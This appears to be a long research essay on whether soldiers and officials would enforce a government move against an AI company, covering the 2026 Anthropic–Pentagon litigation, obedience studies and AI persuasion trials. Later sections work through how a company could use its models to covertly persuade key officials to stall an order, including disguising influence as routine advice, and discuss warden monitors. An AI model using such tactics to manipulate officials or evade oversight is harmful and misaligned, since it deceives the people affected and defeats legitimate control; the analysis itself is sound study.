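The Washington appeals court upheld the remaining designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate Claude's design. Lin, applying a different statute, had found no evidence for such a fear. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in mid-November. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon had removed Claude with a court's approval, while Lin's ruling protected civilian agencies' freedom to use it.

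### Legality and dependence

Officials in the three American cases treated an order as lawful until a court with the final say ruled otherwise. The army stayed at Montgomery Ward while a judge allowed it, Truman gave up the mills on the day he lost in court, and agencies that had banned Claude stopped enforcing the ban when Lin blocked it. Perceived legality therefore explains when officials stopped obeying much better than when they started. No agency in 2026 is known to have waited for its lawyers before cutting off Claude, and the order they obeyed so quickly turned out to be illegal. The lawyers in Seoul who objected to seizing the election commission's servers were more careful, but soldiers were about to rely on their advice about entering a building.

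Wagner fits this pattern badly. The security service opened a criminal case against Prigozhin on the first night, and Putin called the march treason on television the next morning. Nobody in Rostov could have thought the march lawful, yet many soldiers and officials stood aside. Knowing that the company was clearly breaking the law did little to make them act when fighting it was dangerous and their orders were vague.

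The evidence that dependence slows officials comes mainly from one comparison. On the same afternoon, agencies that used Claude lightly and the Pentagon, which used it in a war, received orders to stop using it. The agencies mostly needed hours or days, while the Pentagon needed about seven months. Sympathy for Anthropic can hardly explain the difference, because the Pentagon's leaders were the most hostile to the company. Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, but none of them had an order to carry out.

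An obvious weakness of this comparison is that the Pentagon's dependence on the company made the government ask for less. The order itself gave the Pentagon six of the seven months it took, so Trump and Hegseth had allowed for that dependence before any subordinate could cause a delay. Disobedience can account for five weeks at most. In the steel seizure, too, the government needed the product so badly that it left the companies' presidents in charge. Montgomery Ward sold nothing that the soldiers needed, and they removed its chairman from the building within a day.

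A government's dependence on a company's AI might protect the company less if the state moved against the company itself. A model that the Pentagon has installed on its own systems keeps working whatever happens to its maker. Anthropic gave uncontested evidence that it could not alter or shut down such a model. A government could therefore arrest the company's executives and keep using the model it already had. The government would be in a much weaker position if the model ran on the company's servers, or if it needed a new version every few weeks.

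None of these firms is known to have used AI to influence the people enforcing the orders. Avery and the steel companies could not have, because such AI did not exist yet. Prigozhin had founded Russia's best-known troll farm, yet he addressed soldiers in voice messages on Telegram, telling them that their ministry had lied and that anyone who resisted would be destroyed. Anthropic argued its case in interviews, a public statement and court filings. It could not have used the Claude models inside the Pentagon to lobby the staff removing them, because it had no access to those models and could not see what people typed into them.

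## Surveys and laboratory studies of obedience

The officials who cut off Claude within hours never had to say whether they had considered refusing. In surveys, many American soldiers and officers say they would refuse certain orders. When psychologists gave people orders in a laboratory, most obeyed far more readily than experts had predicted. Nearly all of this research concerns orders to hurt somebody, so the findings need some adjustment before they apply to orders to move against a data center.

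### What American troops say they would refuse

In June 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty American troops. The headline result, reported by UMass Amherst (2025) and in Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025), was that about 80 per cent recognised a duty to disobey unlawful orders. That figure seems to count everyone except the 9 per cent who would "obey any order", the 9 per cent who didn't know and the 2 per cent who had no comment. If so, it includes some troops who gave quite vague answers.

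Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, who worked on the poll, describe the answers in Asia Times. When the lab asked troops to describe unlawful orders in their own words, about a quarter wrote about orders that were "obviously" wrong, criminal or unconstitutional. Just over 40 per cent gave specific examples. The most common was harming civilians, which 26 per cent mentioned. Others included torturing prisoners and harming American troops. A few people mentioned current politics, such as using the military to carry out deportations. None of the examples that Carpenter and Santoso report involves a company or its property.

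The lab also listed several acts and asked which were so obviously unlawful that respondents would have no choice but to disobey. According to OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025), 45 per cent chose shooting unarmed civilians, 43 per cent starving a civilian population, 37 per cent torturing prisoners and only 27 per cent deporting people without due process. Most of these troops accepted the general duty to disobey, but fewer than half applied it to shooting unarmed civilians, one of the clearest war crimes.

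Small changes to the questionnaire noticeably changed the answers. When the lab began by asking troops whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 per cent said yes, compared with 56 per cent of those who had first answered questions about unlawful orders. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by eight percentage points. These effects are large for a few sentences of text, but the reminder was true and rested on settled law. There is no such rule against entering a data centre, so soldiers ordered into one could not be given a similar reminder.

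The lab and the polling company YouGov also surveyed 750 veterans and serving personnel that month. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that 44 per cent would take part in the nuclear bombing of a city and 42 per cent would refuse. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during the survey, and support for the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons fell by ten points. So military opinion may be able to shift within a fortnight, about as long as a standoff with a company might last. But the lab split its respondents into three phases. If these were roughly equal, each had about 250 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of eight points.

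Carpenter and Santoso do not explain how the lab recruited its 818 respondents, so it is hard to know how well they represent the rest of the force. Carpenter is also cautious about what the answers predict. UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* quotes her calling it "a murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey. Some respondents said they would confront a superior directly. Others imagined asking questions, creating diversions, going absent without leave or "becoming violently ill". These indirect responses would be easier to get away with and nearly as useful to a company that only needed time.

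### Senior officers and lawful orders

An order against an AI company would probably look lawful to the people who received it, so how officers treat lawful orders they think are wrong matters more than how they treat unlawful ones. Shulkitas points out in *The Discipline of Refusal* (2026) that American military doctrine requires officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but has no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns.

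Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* presents a survey of 221 students at three US war colleges, which most future generals and admirals attend. They were mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels, with about 20 years of service, and they answered between August 2020 and May 2021. Just over 87 per cent agreed that a senior officer can disobey a lawful but immoral order and still be loyal to a higher good. (The question began by quoting General Mark Milley, then the country's highest-ranking officer, in favour of "disciplined disobedience", which can hardly have discouraged people from agreeing.)

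The survey also asked what officers would do if a civilian leader ignored their advice and went ahead with an immoral decision.

| Response | Share of officers who supported it or thought it likely |
|---|---|
| Go around the chain of command | about 66% |
| "Slow-roll" the decision | about 35% |
| Take active steps to undermine it | about 20% |
| Disobey, then resign publicly or wait to be fired | about 15% |

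More than twice as many officers supported slow-rolling, their own term for foot-dragging, as would openly disobey. This survey result should worry a president most, but it depends heavily on the wording of the questionnaire. Officers were asked to assume that the scenarios were lawful, that they had high confidence in their own assessment and that the decision could be catastrophic. If the president ordered a general to secure a data centre, the general would have to reach that level of certainty alone, from disputed evidence about what a model might do.

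The officers who answered may also have been unusually interested in dissent. About 1,200 students received the survey and 18 per cent replied. If every student willing to slow-roll an order replied, there would be about 77 of them, or 6 per cent of those who received the survey, and the true share is probably between 6 and 35 per cent. There is also evidence of this attitude outside the survey. *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, which draws on six months of fieldwork at a military college, describes an influential view of the officer's profession that favours disobeying such orders, with the Constitution as the justification.

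Officers objected most to an order that would put the military behind one faction during civil unrest. About 55 per cent said they would be likely to resign over it, compared with 43 per cent for interning Americans from "high-threat countries" and 36 per cent for starting an unnecessary war. A raid on an AI company would resemble the first scenario only if the company had close ties to the president's opponents. Even then, resignations would do little to help the company, because generals who resign can be replaced.

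Civilian officials also stall orders. Just Security notes that a US ambassador misled the State Department's leaders about how many American troops were in Syria, and that John Kelly, as Donald Trump's chief of staff, took steps to delay a ban on transgender troops. People in such positions could hold up an order against a company more easily than a colonel could. But these are only the cases that became public, and we can't tell from them how many officials with similar doubts complied. In 2026, by contrast, civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly.

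### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he called a study of learning. Each volunteer read word pairs to a learner in the next room and punished each mistake with an electric shock. The switches went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but volunteers heard him cry out, demand to be released and finally fall silent. If a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter in the room told them to continue. Psychiatrists who read a description of the study predicted that roughly one person in 800 would go to 450 volts, but 25 of the 40 volunteers in the best-known version did.

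Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 volunteers, and found that 44 per cent of volunteers went up to the maximum shock, though the rate varied widely between versions. The right-hand column below gives a rough equivalent for each version in a move against an AI company.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Rough equivalent |
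|---|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 (93%) | Drafting the order or driving the trucks |
| Learner heard but not seen | 25 of 40 (63%) | Cutting off customers in another city |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) | Removing employees who refuse to leave |
| Experimenter leaves (two versions) | 24 of 80 (30%) | An order from a distant headquarters |
| Two experimenters contradict each other | 4 of 20 (20%) | The president and a court disagree |
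| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) | Knowing people who work at the company |
| Two other teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) | Two neighbouring units stay in barracks |
| Nobody tells the teacher to raise the voltage | 1 of 40 (3%) | Vague instructions |

Haslam and colleagues then used logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each feature changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same. By their estimates, two refusing peers divided the odds of full obedience by about 12, experimenters who contradicted each other by about 7.5, and an absent experimenter by about 3. Letting someone else press the switch multiplied the odds by about 9. In the best-known version, the odds were 25 to 15, and dividing them by 12 gives about 1 to 7, or a 12 per cent chance that a volunteer goes to the end.

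These groups were small, and chance could easily produce a difference of 20 percentage points between two groups of 40. In two versions that differed only in which actors played the parts, 65 per cent of volunteers went to the maximum in one and 50 per cent in the other. The effects of seeing peers refuse and of having someone else press the switch are too large to dismiss as chance, but the effect of having the victim in the same room is less certain on its own.

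The standing of the person in charge mattered less than textbooks suggest. When another supposed volunteer took over and chose the shocks, 11 of 20 people still went to the maximum. Moving the study from Yale to a dingy office made no reliable difference. Haslam and colleagues think clear instructions mattered more, although they warn that their result on legitimacy may be unreliable. Many commanders lacked clear instructions during the Wagner mutiny.

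Critics have since used recordings from Milgram's archives to show that the experimenter often went well beyond his script to keep people going. Many volunteers also seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. Both problems make the study weaker evidence that ordinary people will knowingly torture a stranger. The volunteers' doubts matter less for an order against a company, because soldiers guarding a server hall could also reasonably believe that they were hurting nobody.

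Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating the full experiment. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a version that stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. Seventy per cent of his volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent at the same point in Milgram's study. When an actor posing as another volunteer refused first, 63 per cent still carried on. The refusal had a much weaker effect than Milgram found, possibly because Burger's refuser was alone and stopped at 90 volts, before the learner had asked to leave. A single unit that stayed in barracks for reasons nobody understood might have just as little influence on other units.

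### Soldiers in the laboratory

Milgram's volunteers were civilians. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has studied both civilians and soldiers, using many short trials in which people can give someone a real electric shock. She reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that 27 of the about 800 people she had tested disobeyed her, 21 of them to spare the victim.

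Much of Caspar's work concerns the sense of agency, a person's feeling of controlling their own actions. She measures it indirectly because direct questions invite flattering answers. Participants press a key, hear a tone a fraction of a second later and estimate the delay. People tend to judge the delay shorter when they have acted voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) found that people felt less agency when someone ordered them to give a shock than when they chose to. The people giving the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves, so perhaps nobody in a long chain of command feels fully responsible.

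*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared privates with junior and senior officer cadets. Working in a strict hierarchy seemed to weaken participants' sense of agency even when they chose freely, but trained officers did not show this loss. If a weak sense of agency makes obedience easier, officers are more likely than privates to be the first to doubt an order.

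In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether soldiers refuse orders less often than civilians. They put 53 Belgian officer cadets and 56 civilians in a brain scanner. In each of two runs, participants heard 80 orders to shock a victim, whose hand they saw on live video, and 40 orders not to. They earned five cents for every shock, though the cadets' earnings went to charity. Nobody had disobeyed in pilot studies, so the researchers told participants that they were free to refuse.

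Once given permission to refuse, every cadet did so at least once. Between 62 and 66 per cent of cadets, depending on the run, refused to give a shock in at least a tenth of trials, compared with 71 to 75 per cent of civilians. Military training therefore made some difference, but permission to refuse probably made a much larger one. That permission came from the person giving the orders, which must have been reassuring. An officer told by a judge that an order was void would have some of the same reassurance, but their commander would still want it carried out.

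### Why people refuse more often in surveys

Someone answering a survey has time to think and no superior in the room, and the question usually makes clear that the order is wrong. Milgram's volunteers had to work that out for themselves while a scientist told them to keep giving electric shocks. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reviews several explanations for why they obeyed. People dislike openly defying an authority, these volunteers were surprised because they had expected a memory test, and people tend to continue what they have started. Each shock was also just slightly stronger than the last. Similar small steps could lead officials to obey if a dispute moved from a ban to a search warrant and then to an occupation.

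Laboratory results could overstate or understate how readily soldiers obey. Soldiers might obey more than Milgram's volunteers did, because they risk prison by refusing and the volunteers risked only embarrassment. But officers might obey less, because they can telephone each other or consult a lawyer, while a volunteer is alone with a stranger for an hour. Carpenter and Santoso cite research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead on real cases of soldiers who disobeyed illegal orders. She found that when some troops refuse, even indirectly, others find it easier to do the same.

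Neither kind of research has used an order against a company, largely because both grew out of concern about atrocities. Milgram wanted to understand how ordinary people had taken part in the Holocaust, and the Human Security Lab asks about war crimes. Both needed orders that were plainly wrong, whereas people don't agree on whether an order to close a data centre should be obeyed. Researchers could still study such an order fairly easily by giving officers a simulated one and varying whether it came with a warrant, whether a court had contradicted it and whether another unit was already waiting.

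Without such a study, the existing results mostly suggest that soldiers and officials would obey. Only 27 per cent of troops thought that deportation without due process was obviously unlawful, so very few would say that about seizing a building full of computers, and the refusals they described would seldom apply. No victim would be screaming, and most enforcers would be several steps away from any harm the order did, like the volunteers in Milgram's experiments who read out word pairs while someone else gave the shocks. Almost every soldier would have a superior close by, even if headquarters were far away. Of Milgram's versions, the one in which two experimenters contradicted each other points to the most plausible cause of disobedience, since a company with good lawyers could well get a court to contradict the president.

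### How much sympathy a company could expect

Soldiers who liked an AI company might look harder for reasons to delay. Nobody seems to have polled enforcers on this, but surveys of American adults have repeatedly found more people worried about AI than excited about it.

Public worry about AI would help a government move against an AI company, particularly if it said it was acting because a model had become dangerous. But soldiers are younger and more often male than adults in general, and young men tend to view AI more favourably, so soldiers may be less worried than surveys of all adults suggest.

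Distrust of AI does not always mean support for the government in a dispute with an AI company. In the 2026 dispute, Anthropic was the side that wanted to keep limits on its models, so an officer worried about AI could easily have sympathised with the company. But if a company were defying the state to keep control of a powerful model, the same officer would probably want soldiers to move against it.

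## Experiments on how far AI can persuade people

Soldiers' opinions of an AI company could change during a standoff, and the company could use its own AI models to try to influence them. Since 2024, researchers have tested AI persuasion on roughly 100,000 people in controlled trials. In a typical trial, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat by text with an AI model instructed to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats about something unrelated. An effect of 10 points means people ended up, on average, 10 points closer to the model's side than the control group did.

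Much of this work follows a 2024 experiment in which the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 argue with people who believed in conspiracy theories. The participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought facts had little effect on such people.

### Political opinions and votes

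Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest trials so far. They tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, in conversations of about nine minutes on 707 political issues. On average, the models shifted opinions by 9.4 points. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

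Preferences between candidates for national office seem harder to move. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports trials run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, supporters of Kamala Harris who talked for about six minutes with a pro-Trump model moved almost four points towards Trump. Among people in Canada who talked with a pro-Carney model, the share who said they would vote for Mark Carney rose by about five percentage points. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results might not carry over to a real campaign.

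The American trial also measured whether people intended to vote at all. Talking with a model that favored their own candidate made Trump and Harris supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote, but talking with a model that favored the opponent did not measurably discourage them. A company facing the army would want soldiers to stay at home, and this result suggests that it may be harder to talk people out of something they already mean to do than to encourage them to do it.

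### Contests with human persuaders

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), concluded that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. A newer paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reached a stronger conclusion. It compared AI models with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations, most of them on ten British policy questions. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

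The 56 elite human debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
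| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human typing speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 |

No individual person reliably did better than the AI. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with people from the human groups.

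When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This decline would matter to a company that tried to win over the army a year in advance, but much less in a two-week standoff, because even in the 2025 trials more than a third of the effect remained after a month.

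People in these conversations lost nothing by being persuaded, but *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) put money at stake on both sides. Its 1,242 participants either took a quiz, with a reward for correct answers, or earned money by steering quiz takers towards particular answers, some of them wrong. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the persuader, quiz takers chose the answer it argued for on 67.5 per cent of questions, compared with 59.9 per cent when the persuader was human. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent right. That fell to 62 per cent when a person argued for the wrong answers and to 55 per cent when Claude did.

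But the model's advantage shrank by about one point with each question, and a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found no significant overall advantage over people. Once a quiz taker had clearly seen through one of Claude's wrong answers, the share of later questions on which they followed its advice dropped from 73 to 61 per cent. There was no such drop for human persuaders. A colonel who caught an AI system in one lie might therefore discount its later claims, including the true ones.

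### What makes AI persuasive

Most of the evidence suggests that a model's persuasiveness depends on how much information it provides. In their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. In the Canadian election trial, a pro-Poilievre model raised his share of the vote by about seven points when it could use facts and by about two and a half when it could not.

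The contest with the debaters supports the same explanation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when it had no limits. At human speed it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. If the AI had any insight into people's minds that the debaters lacked, it didn't help once the AI had to write as slowly as they did.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 trials, fact-checking rated 81 per cent of them as accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more errors. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 per cent of the time when told to provide information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how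 many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the listener felt lied to.

Soldiers and officials could check some claims more easily than these participants. A legal adviser can find out in minutes whether a judge has blocked an operation. Checking 37 claims about emergency powers, hospital systems and what an unreleased model can do would take much longer, and that might be enough for a company trying to delay the operation.

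Post-training, the adjustments an AI company makes to a model after its main training, can add to its persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that a tenfold increase in a model's computing power added only about 1.6 points. The researchers also trained a second model on some 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most. Using it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI is therefore available to more than the leading AI companies, and the government could use it on its own soldiers.

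Results on personal tailoring are mixed. In the debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics. With this information, it was about 80 per cent more likely than a human debater to increase the opponent's agreement, according to the summary in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026). But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger 2025 trials, tailoring added only 0.4 points on average. Eder and colleagues also had 1,000 people talk with GPT-5. Participants rated the model as more trustworthy and persuasive when it shared their opinion, but matching their personality had little effect.

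These trials mostly used only a few facts about each person, such as party preference and answers to a personality questionnaire. Nobody has tested what a model could do with ten years of a general's emails or the details of an old disciplinary inquiry. The results give good reason to doubt that tailoring messages to thousands of soldiers would achieve much, but weaker reason to doubt that targeting one person could work.

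### Purchases, petitions and donations

An enforcer's opinion helps a company only if it changes what the enforcer does. A few trials have measured actions, all of them cheap.

| Action | After AI persuasion | Comparison | Most it could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sponsored e-book | 61% chose one | 22% with an ordinary search page | A slightly worse book |
| Signing a real petition | 13 and 20 percentage points more signed, in two trials | Neutral chat | A name and an email address |
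| Giving part of a £1 bonus to charity | 21p more than after a neutral chat | 7p more after talking with a professional fundraiser | £1 |

The e-book figures come from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 people chose a book from a real catalogue. A random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Putting sponsored books first in a chat barely changed what people chose, but when the model was told to promote them, people chose them nearly three times as often as they did with an ordinary search page. When the model was told to hide what it was doing, 41 per cent still chose a sponsored book, and people's accuracy at spotting the promoted titles was below 10 per cent.

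However, most participants did not care much about the outcome, and such choices are easy to steer. When offered a dollar in place of their book, between 61 and 70 per cent took the dollar.

This trial still suggests a plausible way to influence an official. An agency lawyer who asked an AI model for precedents on the Defense Production Act would be looking for advice, as the shoppers were, and might not notice if the model left out the best ones. But the company would need to control the model, which would be easier on its own servers than on the government's.

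In the petition trials reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature, although it still raised signing by 16 points. A mixture of all the techniques, which included helping people plan what to do and asking for small commitments first, raised it by 24. The lack of a correlation between changes in opinion and signatures is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one trial compared only 15 versions and the other only eight. But it is a good reason not to treat a 10-point change in opinion as a 10-point change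 in behaviour.

The same trials mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause and the actions of people who already had. If soldiers responded similarly, a company would gain little by arguing with loyal officers. It would do better to find officers who already thought the order wrong and give them a reason and a way to act. The war college survey, in which about a third of officers were open to slow-rolling an immoral decision, suggests that there could be some such officers, though the company would still have to identify them.

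### Warnings and a second AI

Simple defences against AI persuasion seem to work fairly well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had people read a few sentences before talking with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, warning them that AI models can sound confident, can have instructions to persuade and may present only one side. In two trials with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinion by about 48 per cent. This was an average reduction of only about two points, because the models did not move people far even without the warning. Telling people which side the model would take made no detectable difference, and the warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

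An army could read out such a warning at a morning briefing. But in the e-book trial, a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label had no significant effect, and 56 per cent of people still chose a sponsored book. Perhaps people resist a political argument once they know its purpose, but feel less need to resist a recommendation they asked for. If so, warnings would be better at protecting a colonel from a stranger's messages than at protecting a lawyer from a biased research tool.

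Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a defence that might help the lawyer more. A second AI model, the warden, reads the conversation and privately warns the user when it detects manipulation, but it cannot block anything. The 120 participants made decisions such as whom to hire, where to invest and whether to give a coding assistant access to all their files. A model with a hidden goal got the decision it was pushing for 65 per cent of the time without a warden and 30 per cent with one. The warden was weaker than the model it monitored, which is encouraging for a government whose own AI might be worse than the company's.

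The sample was small, and some people would have made the bad decision without manipulation. The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by about nine points. A government could install wardens on official computers much more easily than on soldiers' own phones.

A company's reputation could also limit its influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had reason to think it was politically biased. A company openly defying an elected president would look partisan to many of the soldiers it most needed to persuade, and the president would certainly call it partisan.

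### From a changed opinion to a disobeyed order

None of these trials specifically recruited soldiers, police or officials, and there appears to be no published trial of AI persuasion on enforcers with an order to carry out. Most participants came from paid online panels. The closest evidence on experts is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. That comparison doesn't show whether experts are harder for AI to persuade, and knowing a lot about British policy is different from a general's knowledge of military law.

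Participants had also agreed to talk and often stayed for ten minutes or more because they were paid, whereas an officer can close the chat window. Participants risked at most a pound or a quiz bonus, while a soldier who disobeys may go to prison. Participants also heard only one side of the argument, from one stranger, and had no commander telling them to do the opposite.

Soldiers might be easier to influence than the people in these experiments in some ways. Hesitating can take less effort than signing a petition, since it can mean doing nothing for an afternoon. A company would also not need to change a soldier's political views if a doubt about the paperwork was enough to make the soldier hesitate.

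Suppose, generously, that soldiers respond as survey participants do. If a campaign reaches 20 per cent of a force and lowers their willingness to carry out the order by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average across the force falls by 2 points. Suppose also that willingness before the campaign follows a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 15, and that anyone below 50 hesitates. The proportion who hesitate would then rise from 2.3 to 9.1 per cent among the soldiers reached, and from 2.3 to 3.6 per cent across the whole force. In a company of 150, that is about two more soldiers, and their captain could leave them behind.

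The example assumes that each soldier decides independently, although a few who visibly waver can change what a whole unit expects. It also assumes that the campaign can reach one soldier in five during a confrontation, when commanders may well have collected the soldiers' phones.

Now suppose the company ignores the soldiers and approaches 30 key officials individually. One or two well-placed people could hold up the order, so the officials' average opinion hardly matters. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being persuaded to stall, the chance that at least one will is 79 per cent (1 − 0.95³⁰). But these officials have security officers and know that others want to influence them. If each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting the approach, somebody almost certainly will, and the others will then be warned. The company would have to disguise the approach, perhaps as ordinary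 advice from a tool the officials already used.

No trial has measured the real percentages, and invented ones like these cannot show how likely the plan is to work. Researchers can estimate an average shift of a few points because they have thousands of participants, but only a few dozen people hold the relevant government posts, and no ethics committee would let anyone try to turn them against their superiors.

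### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Some people expect future AI systems to be far more persuasive than these. One reason is that human ability has not proved to be a limit, since the AI was more persuasive than the best debaters available even after they were coached. Another is that developers have obvious improvements left to try. The published trials mostly trained or instructed models to change opinions, but a developer could train one to change actions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in much of this research, withholds most of the conversations from the 2026 contest, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. A large AI company has far more conversations of its own that it could use for this purpose.

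The trials were also short, so they could not show what might happen if an official had used the same assistant every day for a year, found it reliable and told it a lot about themselves. They also did not include a voice on the telephone or a team of AI agents posing as different people.

The opposing view is that people are hard to persuade and that AI is already close to the limit. Argyle's commentary on the 2025 trials, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), describes the models as effective but not extraordinary persuaders. If the measured trend held, a hundred times more computing power would add only about three points. The 2025 trials estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and the models in the 2026 contest achieved 13 or 14. The issues and control groups differed, so the two figures are not strictly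 comparable, but they show no sign of a large increase within a year.

Reading speed may also limit persuasion. In the contest with the debaters, going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If persuasion rises by the same amount each time the number of claims triples, the next four points would require about 110 claims. The AI already wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read. Three times as many would take 24 minutes, and few officers would read that much from a stranger while waiting for orders. A model could try to choose better claims instead of adding more, but the small gains from tailoring suggest that this is difficult.

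The case for a ceiling is stronger for a single text conversation with a stranger than for persuasion in general. Several large trials of such conversations found similar effects, roughly 10 to 15 points for political issues and less for presidential candidates. The best evidence on repeated contact is the quiz, where the AI's influence declined over ten questions, mainly because people noticed when it was wrong. But an official whose assistant gave good advice for a year and misled them only once, on the day of the order, would have no earlier errors to learn from.

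## Influence campaigns aimed at soldiers and officials

In a military exercise, NATO researchers used ordinary social media to try to make soldiers disobey orders, which is the closest thing to a trial on real enforcers. Governments have also tried for decades to persuade each other's forces not to fight, and some now use AI to do it. The targets of these campaigns had far more to lose than the volunteers in persuasion trials. But the campaigns had no control groups, and the people who describe them often have reason to exaggerate the results or keep them secret.

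### An experiment on soldiers during an exercise

In 2018 a team from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, joined the mock enemy in an allied country's military exercise. The team tested how much it could learn about the soldiers online, and whether it could use that information to make them leave their positions or neglect their duties. *The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* (Bay and Biteniece, 2019) reports that the team succeeded at both.

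After preparing for three to four weeks, the team identified every member of some units and located several battalions. *Camouflage for the Digital Domain* (Bay, Batrla and Twetman, 2020), a follow-up report, adds that the team identified more than 150 soldiers, spent about $60 on advertising and got individual soldiers to leave their positions against orders. The team also found the names of relatives and partners, and some soldiers' dating profiles. The centre's director, Janis Sarts, said that "everybody has a button", according to *NATO Troops Were Located, Tricked Into Disobeying Orders in Research Experiment*.

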